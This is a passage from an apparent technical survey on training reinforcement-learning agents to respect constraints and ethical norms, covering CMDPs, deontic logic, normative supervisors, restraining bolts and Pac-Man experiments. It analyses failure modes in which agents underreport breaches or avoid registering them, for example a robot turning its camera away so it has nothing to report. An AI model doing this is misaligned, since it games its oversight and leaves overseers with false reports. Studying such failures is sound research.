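| Training method | Mean return | Episodes with a killing | Episodes with more than one | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded utility, at most 1 per episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, at most 0.5 on average | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
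| Weighted penalty, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

In the worst hundred of a thousand episodes, the first agent would have about 4 episodes with two killings and 96 with one, which gives the average of 1.04.

The weighted agent is a poor comparison because it earned its higher return by killing almost twice as often per step. The Lagrangian agent is a fairer comparison, and the thresholded utility's gain over it is small. Per thousand episodes, the agent with the thresholded utility had about nine fewer with a second killing but about 80 more with at least one. With three seeds, the difference of 80 may be due to chance. Singh and colleagues describe the Lagrangian agent as leaking past the same budget, but its training only limited the average to 0.5, and by these figures it stayed within that limit.

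Singh and colleagues argue for limits per episode because good conduct in one episode does not bring back a creature killed in another. That is a reason to want fewer killings in total, which the average already measures, but it does not show that five killings in one episode are worse than five spread over ten. A limit per episode needs a further reason. There might be one in the hospital example if each round covers a different ward, since the patients in each ward are entitled to a quiet night however quiet the other wards are. Singh and colleagues accept that the average is the right target for limits on power or bandwidth, where a saving in one episode makes up for excess in another.

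A limit can also cover many episodes at once. Brantley and colleagues study a learner that must, with high probability, keep its total resource use within a budget across all episodes, including while it is learning. For the robots, the budget might be 60 wakings in 100 rounds. If the rounds are independent, the steady robot would exceed it about 2% of the time and the erratic robot about 20%, so a total budget partly distinguishes the robots even though their averages are equal.

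### What the controls found

Unlike the other agents, the agent with the thresholded utility could observe its running totals. Singh and colleagues therefore gave the same observations to agents trained on weighted penalties. At a return of 32.5, the worst tenth of these agents' episodes averaged 1.12 killings, close to the 1.18 for a weighted agent without the observations at a return of 32.9. Observing the totals made little difference to agents whose reward did not depend on them. The thresholded utility did better than either at a higher return, so the improvement came from the objective rather than the added observations.

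Raising the limit from one killing to two and then four did not increase the reward. Mean return fell from 34.2 to 34.0 to 33.2, while the average number of killings in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.04 to 1.50 to 2.10. Singh and colleagues conclude that the first killing accounts for most of the temptation. The fall in return must come from chance or imperfect training, since an agent with a limit of four could have behaved exactly like one with a limit of one.

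On Sustainability, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations with the thresholded utility and 3.73 with the Lagrangian method, at similar returns. The share of episodes with more than one violation was 10% with the thresholded utility and 55% with the Lagrangian method. The thresholded utility's figures seem inconsistent, because if a tenth of all episodes had two or more violations, the worst tenth should average at least two. Averaging the three seeds separately could explain the discrepancy if they behaved very differently, and Singh and colleagues do report that one seed collapsed. They also set the penalty per violation at 1, when a violation gained the agent only about 1.1 points, so the agent had little reason to use its budget. The Sustainability result is therefore weaker evidence than the larger gap between the methods suggests.

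Another comparison asked whether the designer should write the utility down or fit it to examples. Singh and colleagues recorded episodes from agents they had already trained and used their own rule to label which of two episodes was better. They then trained a small neural network to give the better episode w a higher score than the worse episode l. The model behind this training, known as Bradley–Terry, assumes that

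$$\Pr(w\text{ preferred to }l)=\sigma\big(u(R_w,v_w)-u(R_l,v_l)\big)$$

On No Killing, the fitted utility did as well as the strict version of the written one, with returns of 31.1 and 30.9. On Proportional Force it did worse, with 35.2 against 36.7, and its results varied much more between seeds. Even the unconstrained agent almost never broke the Proportional Force rule, so no recorded episode contained more than one violation, and the network extrapolated wrongly to episodes with two or three. For an episode with 40 points, it gave three violations a score of −21.9 and one violation a score of −26.2, so an agent that had already broken the rule once could raise its score by breaking it again. Because the labels came from a written rule, the test shows what can be lost by fitting a utility to labels, but not whether an agent could learn ethics from people.

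Singh and colleagues acknowledge several other limitations. Proportional Force measures distance, not danger, so killing an archer who is shooting from six tiles away counts as a violation. The step rewards add up exactly to the utility only without discounting, and the discounting they used shifted returns by up to 3 or 4 points, more than the 2.9 points the agent gave up to stay within one killing per episode. They tested their method in only one game and left a comparison with Sauté RL to future work.

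### A budget of zero and a side constraint

The agent with a limit of one killed a harmless creature in more than half of its episodes and still complied, because a budget of one permits one killing. A prohibition permits none, which in one respect makes it easier to represent than a budget. The number of violations cannot be negative, so if the average is zero, every episode that can occur has zero violations, and a limit on average is equivalent to a limit per episode. Singh and colleagues' strict version, with k = 0 and a charge of 10, came close to zero violations with a return of 30.9. Its violation rate works out to roughly one killing in 500 episodes.

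Many philosophers mean something else by a prohibition. In his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick contrasted two ways to take rights seriously. One is to aim to minimise rights violations, which would permit violating one person's rights to prevent several other violations that are at least as bad. The other is to treat rights as *side constraints*, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations. Nozick favoured side constraints because he held that people are ends in themselves and that nobody may sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) reads Nozick as holding that such violations are always wrong, but notes that he nearly takes this back in a footnote.

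The two views lead to different choices when an agent could break a rule once now to avoid breaking it five times later. Suppose the delivery robot must not show patients' names to visitors. A fault will make its screen show five names later in the round. The robot can clear the fault by restarting, but restarting will show one name to a nearby visitor.

Every method described so far favours restarting if restarting and carrying on earn the same reward. The expected cost is 1 with the restart and 5 without it, so any positive weight on cost favours restarting. Under the strict thresholded utility, restarting scores about −10 and carrying on about −50. A CMDP with a limit of zero has no solution, because no policy meets the limit.

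A side constraint restricts the choice of action instead of adding up breaches. If F(s) is the set of forbidden actions in state s, the designer requires

$$\pi(a\mid s)=0\quad\text{for every } a\in F(s)$$

The robot then refuses to restart, whatever happens later. Refusing usually leads to no further violations. If the robot could also switch off its screen before each of the five later displays, for example, it could obey the rule at every step. The dilemma arises only when refusing now leaves it with no permitted action later.

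Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, considers the refusal characteristic of *deontology*, the family of moral theories built on duties and constraints. In his example, a person should not tell a lie now, even if it is the only way to avoid a situation in which she would certainly tell five equally wrong lies. Opponents find this hard to accept, since someone who thinks a lie so bad should presumably want to tell fewer of them. Nozick's reason meets this objection if the six names belong to six patients, because the restart then exposes one of them for the benefit of five others. But if the same patient's name would appear every time, showing it once benefits the person it harms, and she would presumably choose one exposure over five. A designer who follows Nozick's reasoning would need a rule that distinguishes between these cases, which the set F(s) can do only if the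 state records whose name each action would show.

A side constraint of this kind would not suit the motor limit, because an engineer would let the motor run hot for one second to avoid five hot seconds later. The shield described earlier looks ahead for this reason. In this case the ethical constraint differs from the physical one, even though a sensor could count breaches of either.

### Prohibitions when the facts are uncertain

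A list of forbidden actions is useful only if the robot can tell whether an action is on it. A badge reader can misread a badge, so the robot may be unsure whether handing over a parcel would break the rule that parcels go only to the addressee. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) argue that absolute prohibitions cannot handle such cases.

1. An absolute prohibition forbids a kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, however much good the act would do.
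2. People are hardly ever certain whether an act is of the forbidden kind.
3. The prohibition cannot apply whenever the chance is above zero, because it would then forbid almost everything, including driving a friend to the airport.
4. It cannot apply only at a probability of 100%, because it would then almost never apply.
5. It must therefore apply above some threshold probability t.
6. A threshold can permit each of two acts and forbid doing both, even when neither act affects the other, and this is unacceptable.

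The last premise rests on a case called Two Skiers, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Two skiers are about to trigger separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier threatening it. The theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but never someone who endangers others innocently, and nobody knows which these skiers are. Suppose t is 5% and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible, but shooting both is forbidden because the chance that at least one is innocent is 2 × 0.04 − 0.04² = 7.84%. If the theory instead judges each shot separately, a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet may shoot them with two bullets but not with one.

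The robot faces the same difficulty. Suppose each handover has a 0.6% chance of reaching the wrong person. A threshold of 1% per handover permits all 40 handovers in a round, even though the chance of at least one mistake over the round is about 21%. A threshold of 1% per round makes the robot stop after its first parcel.

One reply is to reject the last premise and apply the threshold to sequences of acts. Two acts may then each be allowed alone but not together, which is odd for a prohibition but normal for a budget. A robot with 3 units of energy left can climb either of two staircases that use 2 units each, but not both. So a designer who caps the chance of a breach in each episode has replaced the prohibition with a risk budget. An ordinary CMDP can enforce this cap, because the chance of at least one breach is never greater than the expected number of breaches. Limiting the expected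 number to 0.01 per episode keeps the chance within 1%.

Huemer objects that this approach fails for long sequences. If a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of t, its total risk will still almost certainly exceed t over millions of trials, so the theory would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice. If each juror instead counts only the risks from her own past verdicts, one jury might need 95% certainty of guilt and another 99%. Similarly, the hospital robot might have to refuse a handover in the evening that it could have made in the morning, and its designer would have to decide whether to count other robots' risks too.

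Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend a threshold for each person. If the prohibition rests on what an individual is entitled to object to, the risk to one skier does not add to the risk to the other, and shooting both is permissible. In training, this means keeping a running total of risk for each patient, much as a privacy budget covers one person's data. One handover for each of forty patients would be permissible at a risk of 0.6% each, but a second handover for the same patient would take her total over her limit of 1%.

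Huemer replies that the problem returns whenever several acts endanger the same person, and that thresholds per person have a worse consequence. With a 10% threshold, a soldier could not end a war by shooting one person who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. He could, however, end it by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying its million innocent inhabitants, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%. Similarly, a robot with a 1% threshold could disclose the diagnosis of one randomly chosen patient out of 200, which makes a disclosure certain, but could not take a 1.1% risk of disclosing one particular patient's diagnosis. A designer who uses a limit per person therefore also needs a limit on the total risk across people.

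Thresholds also look arbitrary, since it is hard to say why 0.1% should be acceptable and 0.2% not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this objection partly to Jackson and Smith (2016), in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*. Tarsney derives a threshold from a principle called *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Suppose a man has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. From worst to best, the possible results are breaking a promise, painting without having promised, enjoying the game without having promised, and keeping a promise. Painting dominates the game if the chance that he promised is at least 50%, but not if it is lower.

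This threshold comes with a justification, but it is far too lax for most rules. Tarsney grants that a judge should not ignore a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent, and presents 50% as the weakest standard a deontologist could accept. For a robot, a 50% threshold rules out only handovers that are at least as likely to be wrong as right, so the hospital would still have to choose a stricter one.

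For the skiers, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately and never the combination. He counts the single bullet as two choices if the marksman could also have shot each skier alone. If the marksman can only shoot both or neither, shooting is no longer permitted, which Tarsney concedes is very counterintuitive. In training, his proposal would apply a threshold to each decision and keep no running total, which allows the robot its 21% chance of a mistake per round. The outcome would also depend on how the designer divides up the robot's decisions. Opening forty lockers might pass the test if they open one at a time, but would fail if they can only open together on a single command.

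Huemer prefers to give up absolute prohibitions. If a breach that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, a breach with probability p counts with weight p × W, and no threshold is needed. A fixed penalty in reinforcement learning works the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that keeps the prohibition when the facts are certain. Suppose the value of saving lives can never exceed 100, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Then nobody may knowingly kill an innocent person to save any number of lives, but a risk of up to 10% of killing one can be worth taking.

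Singh and colleagues' strict utility behaves similarly. Their compliant agent earned 30.9 points and the unconstrained agent 37.1. An agent that earned 37.1 points in every episode without a killing, but had a 13% chance of one killing per episode, would score about as well as the compliant agent. The 13% follows from the penalty of 10 and the points available in the game, and nobody chose it as an acceptable risk. A designer who uses a fixed penalty should therefore work out how much risk it allows before training the agent.

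A designer could avoid this trade-off by ranking policies first by their chance of a breach and only then by reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach implausibly fanatical, since it minimises the chance of a breach however much reward is lost. The robot would never leave its charging station if moving added even a one in a billion chance of a wrong delivery.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, suggests a compromise called Filtered Maximization. It assigns a "duty value" to each outcome, discards acts whose expected duty value is too low, and picks the remaining act with the highest expected value. If the act is the choice of a policy, and each breach lowers duty value by a fixed amount, this is a CMDP in which the designer discards policies whose expected cost is too high and maximises reward among the rest. Because the filter uses expected duty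 value, it would treat the steady robot and the erratic one alike.

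## Obligations with exceptions, conflicts and duties after a breach

The delivery robot's rules have so far stood alone, but most real rules come in sets. Suppose the robot can show patients' records on its screen, and the hospital gives it four rules:

- Do not disclose a patient's file.
- In an emergency, disclose the file to the doctors treating the patient.
- After a wrongful disclosure, report the breach.
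- A patient's home address counts as part of the file.

The emergency rule overrides the prohibition, and the reporting rule applies only after the robot has broken the prohibition. The rule about addresses requires nothing by itself, but it widens what the prohibition covers. Emery Neufeld and colleagues at TU Wien developed most of the methods described here for training agents on such rules. They tested these methods in small computer games, so the results show whether an agent can learn rules with this structure, but not whether it would be safe on a ward.

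### The kinds of rule

*Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation and permission. In its notation, O(p | q) means "p is obligatory when q is true". A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. In the doctoral dissertation *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) distinguishes two kinds of permission. An action has weak permission if nothing forbids it, and strong permission if a rule explicitly allows it, even against a general prohibition. "In an emergency the robot *may* disclose the file" would be a strong permission. The hospital's rule is an obligation, so the robot would break it by keeping the file closed.

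A rule is *defeasible* if an exception can override it. The prohibition on disclosure is defeasible, because it holds only until an emergency arises.

A *counts-as* rule links a concrete fact to a more abstract one. In an example of Neufeld's, one rule forbids violating patient privacy, and a counts-as rule classifies opening a particular file as a violation. Without the counts-as rule, the prohibition would not cover opening that file. A designer could get the same effect by listing every forbidden file in the prohibition, but the counts-as rule also records why each one is forbidden.

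A *contrary-to-duty obligation* is a duty that applies only once another duty has been broken. Some of these duties fully compensate for the breach, so an agent may break the main rule as often as it likes if it makes amends each time. Others only make the situation less bad. For example, reporting a disclosure does not make the file private again, so the robot should still avoid the breach whenever it can.

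### Chisholm's puzzle

The simplest system, standard deontic logic, puts an operator O ("it is obligatory that") in front of ordinary statements. In this system, anything that follows logically from obligatory things is obligatory, and nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. It therefore cannot consistently represent the hospital's rules in an emergency, when they both forbid and require disclosure.

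The duty to report causes a subtler problem, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described in 1963. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. The hospital's rules have the same structure if it adds that the robot should not report a breach when there was none. Let d mean that the robot wrongly discloses a file, and r that it reports a breach:

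1. O(¬d)
2. O(¬d → ¬r)
3. d → O(r)
4. d

Lines 1 and 2 imply O(¬r), so the robot must not report. Lines 3 and 4 imply O(r), so it must report. Most people see no contradiction in these four statements and would say that the robot should report, but the statements are inconsistent in standard deontic logic.

Writing line 3 as O(d → r) removes the contradiction, but the duty then adds nothing to O(¬d). Because "if d then r" is true whenever d is false, O(¬d) already implies O(d → r). It also implies O(d → x) for any x, including "if the robot discloses the file, it pins a copy to the notice board".

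Forrester's 1984 puzzle has a similar structure. You ought not to murder, but if you do, you ought to murder gently. A gentle murder is still a murder, so in standard deontic logic a duty to murder gently implies a duty to murder. In the same way, a duty to report your own breach truthfully would imply a duty to commit that breach.

A reward function can also fail to enforce the duty to report a breach. Suppose the robot loses 10 points for any round in which it breaks the rules, and 1 point for the time it takes to go to the nurses' desk and report a breach. After a wrongful disclosure, the robot scores −10 if it stays silent and −11 if it reports, so it learns to stay silent. Deducting 10 points for each broken rule instead gives it a reason to report, because staying silent then scores −20. But this treats a missing report as being as serious as disclosing another patient's file.

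### Temporal logic as a language for constraints

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes sequences of events. It extends ordinary logic with the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). "The motor never exceeds 80 degrees" becomes G(¬hot). The single formula G(disclose → emergency) prohibits disclosure except in an emergency, and G(breach → F report) requires that any breach is eventually reported.

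The difficulty comes when the designer joins the rules into one specification:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{breach}\;\wedge\;\mathsf{G}(\text{breach}\rightarrow\mathsf{F}\,\text{report})$$

A round without a breach satisfies both halves of the specification, but a round with a breach fails the first half, and therefore the whole specification, whether or not the robot reports. An agent trained to maximise its chance of satisfying the specification therefore gains nothing by reporting after a breach. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) describes this as the main duty subsuming the duty after the breach. It also notes that no LTL formula expresses obligation itself, because LTL describes what happens rather than what ought to happen.

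Conflicts cause similar trouble. If a specification combines "never disclose" with "always disclose in an emergency", no round with an emergency can satisfy it. The designer has to write each exception into the prohibition by hand, including any the hospital adds later. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, warns that such translation invites human error, and cites Governatori and Hashmi (2015) for the view that LTL suits simple safety constraints better than legal or ethical norms.

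Neufeld's dissertation offers a partial remedy, though Neufeld accepts much of this criticism. Its algorithm takes a rule set in deontic logic and generates an LTL specification of what the rules jointly require. For the hospital, the specification would have to forbid showing either the file or the address outside an emergency. The algorithm works for many rule sets, and safe-learning methods built for LTL can use the specifications it generates. But Neufeld also shows that LTL cannot represent some rule sets.

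### A supervisor with a theorem prover

Neufeld and colleagues avoided the translation into LTL by letting a program reason in deontic logic while the agent acts. They use *defeasible deontic logic*, which has different arrows for rules without exceptions (→) and rules with exceptions (⇒). The subscript O marks an obligation and C a counts-as rule. The hospital's rules become

$$\begin{aligned}
r_1&:\ \Rightarrow_O \neg\text{disclose}\\
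r_2&:\ \text{emergency}\Rightarrow_O \text{disclose},\qquad r_2>r_1\\
r_3&:\ \text{breach}\Rightarrow_O \text{report}\\
r_4&:\ \text{give address}\rightarrow_C \text{disclose}
\end{aligned}$$

In an emergency both r₁ and r₂ apply, and disclosure is required because r₂ has priority (r₂ > r₁). If the hospital wanted only to permit disclosure, it would replace r₂ with a *defeater*, a rule that blocks the prohibition without creating a duty. Chisholm's contradiction does not arise, because a rule takes effect only once its condition is established, so after a breach r₃ applies and a rule for rounds without a breach does not.

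The *normative supervisor*, which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses this logic to filter an agent's actions, much as a shield does. At each step, it goes through the following stages:

1. It translates the agent's situation into facts, such as "emergency".
2. It adds the rules, and a constraint that the agent can take only one action at a time.
3. It passes everything to a theorem prover called SPINdle, which derives what is obligatory and forbidden. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set.
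4. It removes the forbidden actions, and the agent picks the best of the rest. If every action breaks a rule, the supervisor offers those that do so least.

The supervisor, like a shield added after training, does not help an agent learn to plan around the rules, so Neufeld also used the prover during training. The agent receives a second reward of −1 whenever the prover determines that its chosen action is forbidden. It learns from both rewards, either as a weighted sum or with strict priority for the rules.

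The test was a small version of Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding a ghost. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man can briefly eat the ghost for 200 extra points. The only duty was that Pac-Man must be benevolent. Under the counts-as rules, eating a ghost counts as eating a person, which counts as not being benevolent. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000.

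| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Penalty in training only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone prevented every violation but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had never learned to win within the rules. Combining the two methods gave the best score and almost no violations.

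In a larger maze with two ghosts, Neufeld tested an exception that permitted eating the blue ghost but not the orange one. The trained agent ignored this exception because its observations did not distinguish the ghosts by colour. Once its observations included colour, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game. Similarly, the hospital's robot could learn the emergency exception only if it could observe whether there was an emergency.

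Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies comply best. However, a designer who uses a weighted sum must still choose a weight, and multiplying the penalty by ten has the same effect as multiplying that weight by ten.

Neufeld also acknowledges that training on the prover's verdicts can fail for duties after a breach. Suppose the robot has three actions: keep the file closed, show it and log the breach in a single action, or show it without logging the breach. The robot must keep the file closed and can take only one action, so the prover concludes that the other two are forbidden. This conclusion has no exceptions, so it overrides the duty to report. Both forbidden actions earn −1, so the robot has no reason to log the breach. The problem would not arise if reporting were a separate, later action and the robot's state recorded the breach, because r₃ could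 then take effect.

### Restraining bolts

De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the *restraining bolt* in 2019, naming it after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. It influences an agent only through its rewards. The designer writes each rule as a separate LTL formula over finite runs and attaches a reward to it. A program turns each formula into a *finite automaton*, a machine that changes state when relevant events occur. The automaton for the reporting duty would start in "nothing to report", move to "breach unreported" after a wrongful disclosure, and move back when the robot reports. The agent observes the automaton's state along with its surroundings. This is again state augmentation, which lets ordinary learning algorithms train on rules about past events.

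Separate rewards keep the duty to report distinct from the prohibition. But a conditional rule such as "If there is a breach, report it" is satisfied at every step without a breach, so a robot rewarded for compliance earns the reward for doing nothing, and it can earn more by making its round last longer.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan give an example in which no reward works. A merchant on a small grid earns 50 points for gathering a resource and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. A rule forbids taking wood from trees, and the merchant earns r points at every step that complies. It can also stay in a dangerous area, making 15 useless attempts to escape before it loses 50 points. Later points count less, by a factor γ per step. For the merchant to prefer obeying the rule to taking the wood, and going to market to staying put, r must satisfy

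$$r>50+100\gamma^{6}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r<\frac{50+100\gamma^{8}+50\gamma^{13}}{\gamma^{8}(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4)}$$

With γ = 0.9, r would have to be above 103.1 and below 60.0.

Their alternative, the *normative restraining bolt*, attaches penalties to violations, so an agent gains nothing from steps at which no rule applies. The automaton also resets after a violation, so a second one counts again. For the hospital, a designer might choose these values:

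| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The robot shows a file | −10 |
| The robot shows a file in an emergency | +10 |
| The robot withholds a file that doctors need in an emergency | −20 |
| A wrongful disclosure is still unreported when the round ends | −5 |

In an emergency, the +10 cancels the −10, so showing the file has no net penalty. After a wrongful disclosure, the robot ends with −11 if it reports the disclosure, which takes a point's worth of time, and −15 if it does not, so it reports. If the hospital regarded a report as full compensation, it would penalise only unreported disclosures. The method has no separate counts-as rules, so the designer has to label showing an address as showing a file.

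Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan tested the method on a larger map, training the merchant for 5,000 episodes under each rule set. In one test, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when bandits attacked it there. It had to cross one such area, where it handed over its goods, and it then took a detour around another. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to take the detour. In a test of exceptions, the merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got them back if it wasn't already carrying any, and it took wood once. In a test of deadlines, a 50-point penalty was enough to make it choose a shorter, less profitable route and reach the market before sunset.

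The penalty for keeping the goods was 24 times the penalty for entering the area. That ratio presumably reflects the goods' value to the merchant, not a judgement that keeping them is 24 times as wrong. The researchers used trial and error to find penalties that changed the agent's behaviour, so a more profitable game would have needed larger ones.

### Ranking duties that conflict

Learning by trial and error gets harder when duties conflict. Suppose the robot must report a breach at the nurses' desk within five minutes, just as an emergency team on another floor needs it to bring a file. Neither duty is an exception to the other, but the robot cannot fulfil both.

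In an *ordered normative restraining bolt*, the designer ranks the rules and an algorithm calculates the penalties for breaking them. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary by Neufeld and Ciabattoni, explains that the method treats each rule as a separate objective. The algorithm computes the policies that are best for some combination of penalties, then uses linear programming to find penalties that enforce the ranking. An agent that learns optimal behaviour provably minimises violations when the rules do not conflict, and prioritises the higher-ranked rule when they do. The designer can also switch individual rules off and on again.

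In the test, the merchant had to avoid dangerous areas and reach the market by a deadline, with the deadline ranked higher. It entered one dangerous area because there was no other way forward, but avoided the next, although the route through it offered more resources. One necessary violation therefore did not lead to others. When rules conflict, the supervisor described earlier instead counts an action as fully compliant if it obeys the higher-priority rule. Neufeld considers this right for a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child, but suggests that an agent whose own actions led to the conflict might deserve some penalty.

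*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) aims to fix two drawbacks of the ordered method. First, finding penalties for just two rules on the merchant's small map took up to 256 GB of memory. Second, under a strict (lexicographic) ranking, the agent can neglect everything except the top rule, as with the robot that would never leave its charging station. This had already happened in the larger Pac-Man maze, where the agent trained with strict priority for the rules stood still at its starting point.

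Their solution is to try many combinations of penalties, train an agent on each, and keep the combination whose agents score best on a looser ranking:

$$\zeta=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{G}{r_{\max}}\Big]+\sum_i b^{\,w_i}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{v_{\max}-v_i}{v_{\max}}\Big]$$

G is the agent's task reward, r_max is the highest possible task reward, v_i is the number of times the agent breaks rule i, v_max is the most violations possible, and w_i is the rule's rank, with higher numbers for more important rules. The designer chooses b. Suppose the hospital gives "no wrongful disclosure" rank 2 and "disclose in an emergency" rank 1. By staying at its charger, the robot could cut wrongful disclosures from 1% of the possible number to zero, but it would fail to disclose in half of all emergencies. With b = 10, staying there gains 100 × 0.01 = 1 and loses 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the hospital would prefer a robot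 that goes out. With b = 100, staying gains 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 and loses 100 × 0.5 = 50, so the hospital would prefer a robot that stays at its charger.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler used b = 10 and tried 100 combinations of penalties for each rule set in a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts. They then trained 20 new agents with the chosen penalties and had each play 10,000 games. The table shows averages for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, except in the third row. The agents in that row used deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each action.

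| Rules | Ghosts eaten per game | Other violations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | – | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | 0.005 | – | 839 |
| Eat no ghosts, but blue ones are permitted | 1.90 blue, 0.05 orange | – | 1,214 |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one before reaching 100 points (ranked higher) | 1.03 | Missed the deadline in 3.6% of games | 909 |
| The same, and stop for one turn after eating a ghost | 1.10 | Missed the deadline in 3.3% of games, failed to stop 0.003 times per game | 1,030 |

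In the last two rows, the best possible agent would eat exactly one ghost per game, and the trained agents came close. The last row is closest to the hospital's reporting rule, and it shows that an agent can learn a duty that applies only after it has broken another.

These successes depended on the learning algorithm. Under the rules in the fourth row, deep Q-networks missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. When agents had to learn from images of the screen, training failed on every rule set that contained this conflict. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler attribute the failure to the delay between the agent's choices and the penalty for missing the deadline. A robot would face the same difficulty if it lost points at the end of a round for a breach in its second minute.

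The researchers also varied b for a rule set in which the deadline ranked above a ban on eating orange ghosts. Raising b towards a strict ranking improved compliance with the deadline only slightly but reduced compliance with the ban by much more.

### Probabilistic temporal logic

A designer can also leave room for violations by setting a probability. *Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) can state requirements such as

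$$P_{\ge 0.99}(\neg\text{breach}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{round over})$$

which means that at least 99% of rounds must end without a breach. Because this tolerates a breach in 1% of rounds, the designer can add a separate requirement that every breach lead to a report with probability at least 0.95, and the prohibition does not make that requirement redundant.

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) train agents under such requirements. They base obligation on a philosophical logic in which an agent ought to bring about whatever would be true if it acted optimally. Their algorithm starts with a policy that meets the requirement, then goes through the states one by one. At each state, it calculates how likely each action is to satisfy the requirement, discards actions below the threshold, and switches to the remaining action with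 the highest expected reward if that action improves on the current one.

The published algorithm's check at each state seems too weak. Suppose the robot must have at least a 90% chance of reaching the laboratory without entering a private room. Its policy just meets this requirement because it has a 90% chance of reaching the main corridor safely and is certain to succeed from there. A faster route from the corridor succeeds 90% of the time. The algorithm would allow this route because it meets the 90% threshold from the corridor, but the chance of success from the start would fall to 81%.

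Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm stops at a policy that no single change can improve, which may be far from the best one. In a test with a robot on a six-state grid, it stopped at a policy with a value of 26.0, while the best permitted policy had a value of 78.7. Adding random changes helped it move beyond such policies. Under a stricter requirement, to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy. Makarova and Abbas leave conflicts between norms to future work.

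### Which rules each method can express

| Method | Emergency exception | Address counts as file | Report after a breach | Conflicting duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LTL formula | Written into the prohibition | Through labels | No | No |
| Normative supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | By priority |
| Training on the prover's verdicts | Yes, if the agent can observe emergencies | Yes | Not if disclosing and reporting are one action | By priority |
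| Original restraining bolt | Written into the prohibition | Through labels | Yes, but the agent may stall | By size of reward |
| Normative restraining bolt | Yes | Through labels | Yes | By trial and error |
| Ordered version | Yes | Through labels | Yes | Strict ranking |
| 2026 version with neural networks | Yes | Through labels | Yes | Loose ranking |
| PCTL policy improvement | Written into the formula | Through labels | Expressible, but untested | No |

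Someone still has to write the rules, though *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a 2026 thesis, proposes an algorithm that extracts norms and their possible exceptions from observations. The thesis also offers a preliminary definition of norm avoidance and a partial remedy for it in reinforcement learning agents. Penalties can encourage avoidance. For example, a robot that loses points for unreported breaches could learn to turn its camera away whenever someone might be reading its screen, so that it never registers a breach to report.

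All these methods also depend on correct labels. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler assume a program that labels each state with what is true in it, and note that a faulty one would cause undeserved penalties and missed violations. In Pac-Man, the labels concern the colour of a ghost or the current score. On the ward, the program would have to decide whether a man who asks for a patient's file is a doctor, and whether his reason amounts to an emergency.

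## How language-model agents judge whether a disclosure fits its context

A hospital could let a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, judge who is a doctor and what counts as an emergency. The model can read a request and patient records written in ordinary language, then write the reply. Nobody then has to define "emergency" in advance, but somebody still has to decide what makes a judgement good and check that the model's judgements meet that standard.

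Much of the research on this problem builds on *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. For example, a patient who tells her doctor about an illness keeps her privacy even though the illness is no longer secret, but she loses it if the doctor tells her employer.

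### Five parameters of a disclosure

*Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes an information flow by its sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), type of information and *transmission principle*. The transmission principle covers the terms of the transfer, such as its purpose, a promise of confidentiality, the subject's consent or a legal duty.

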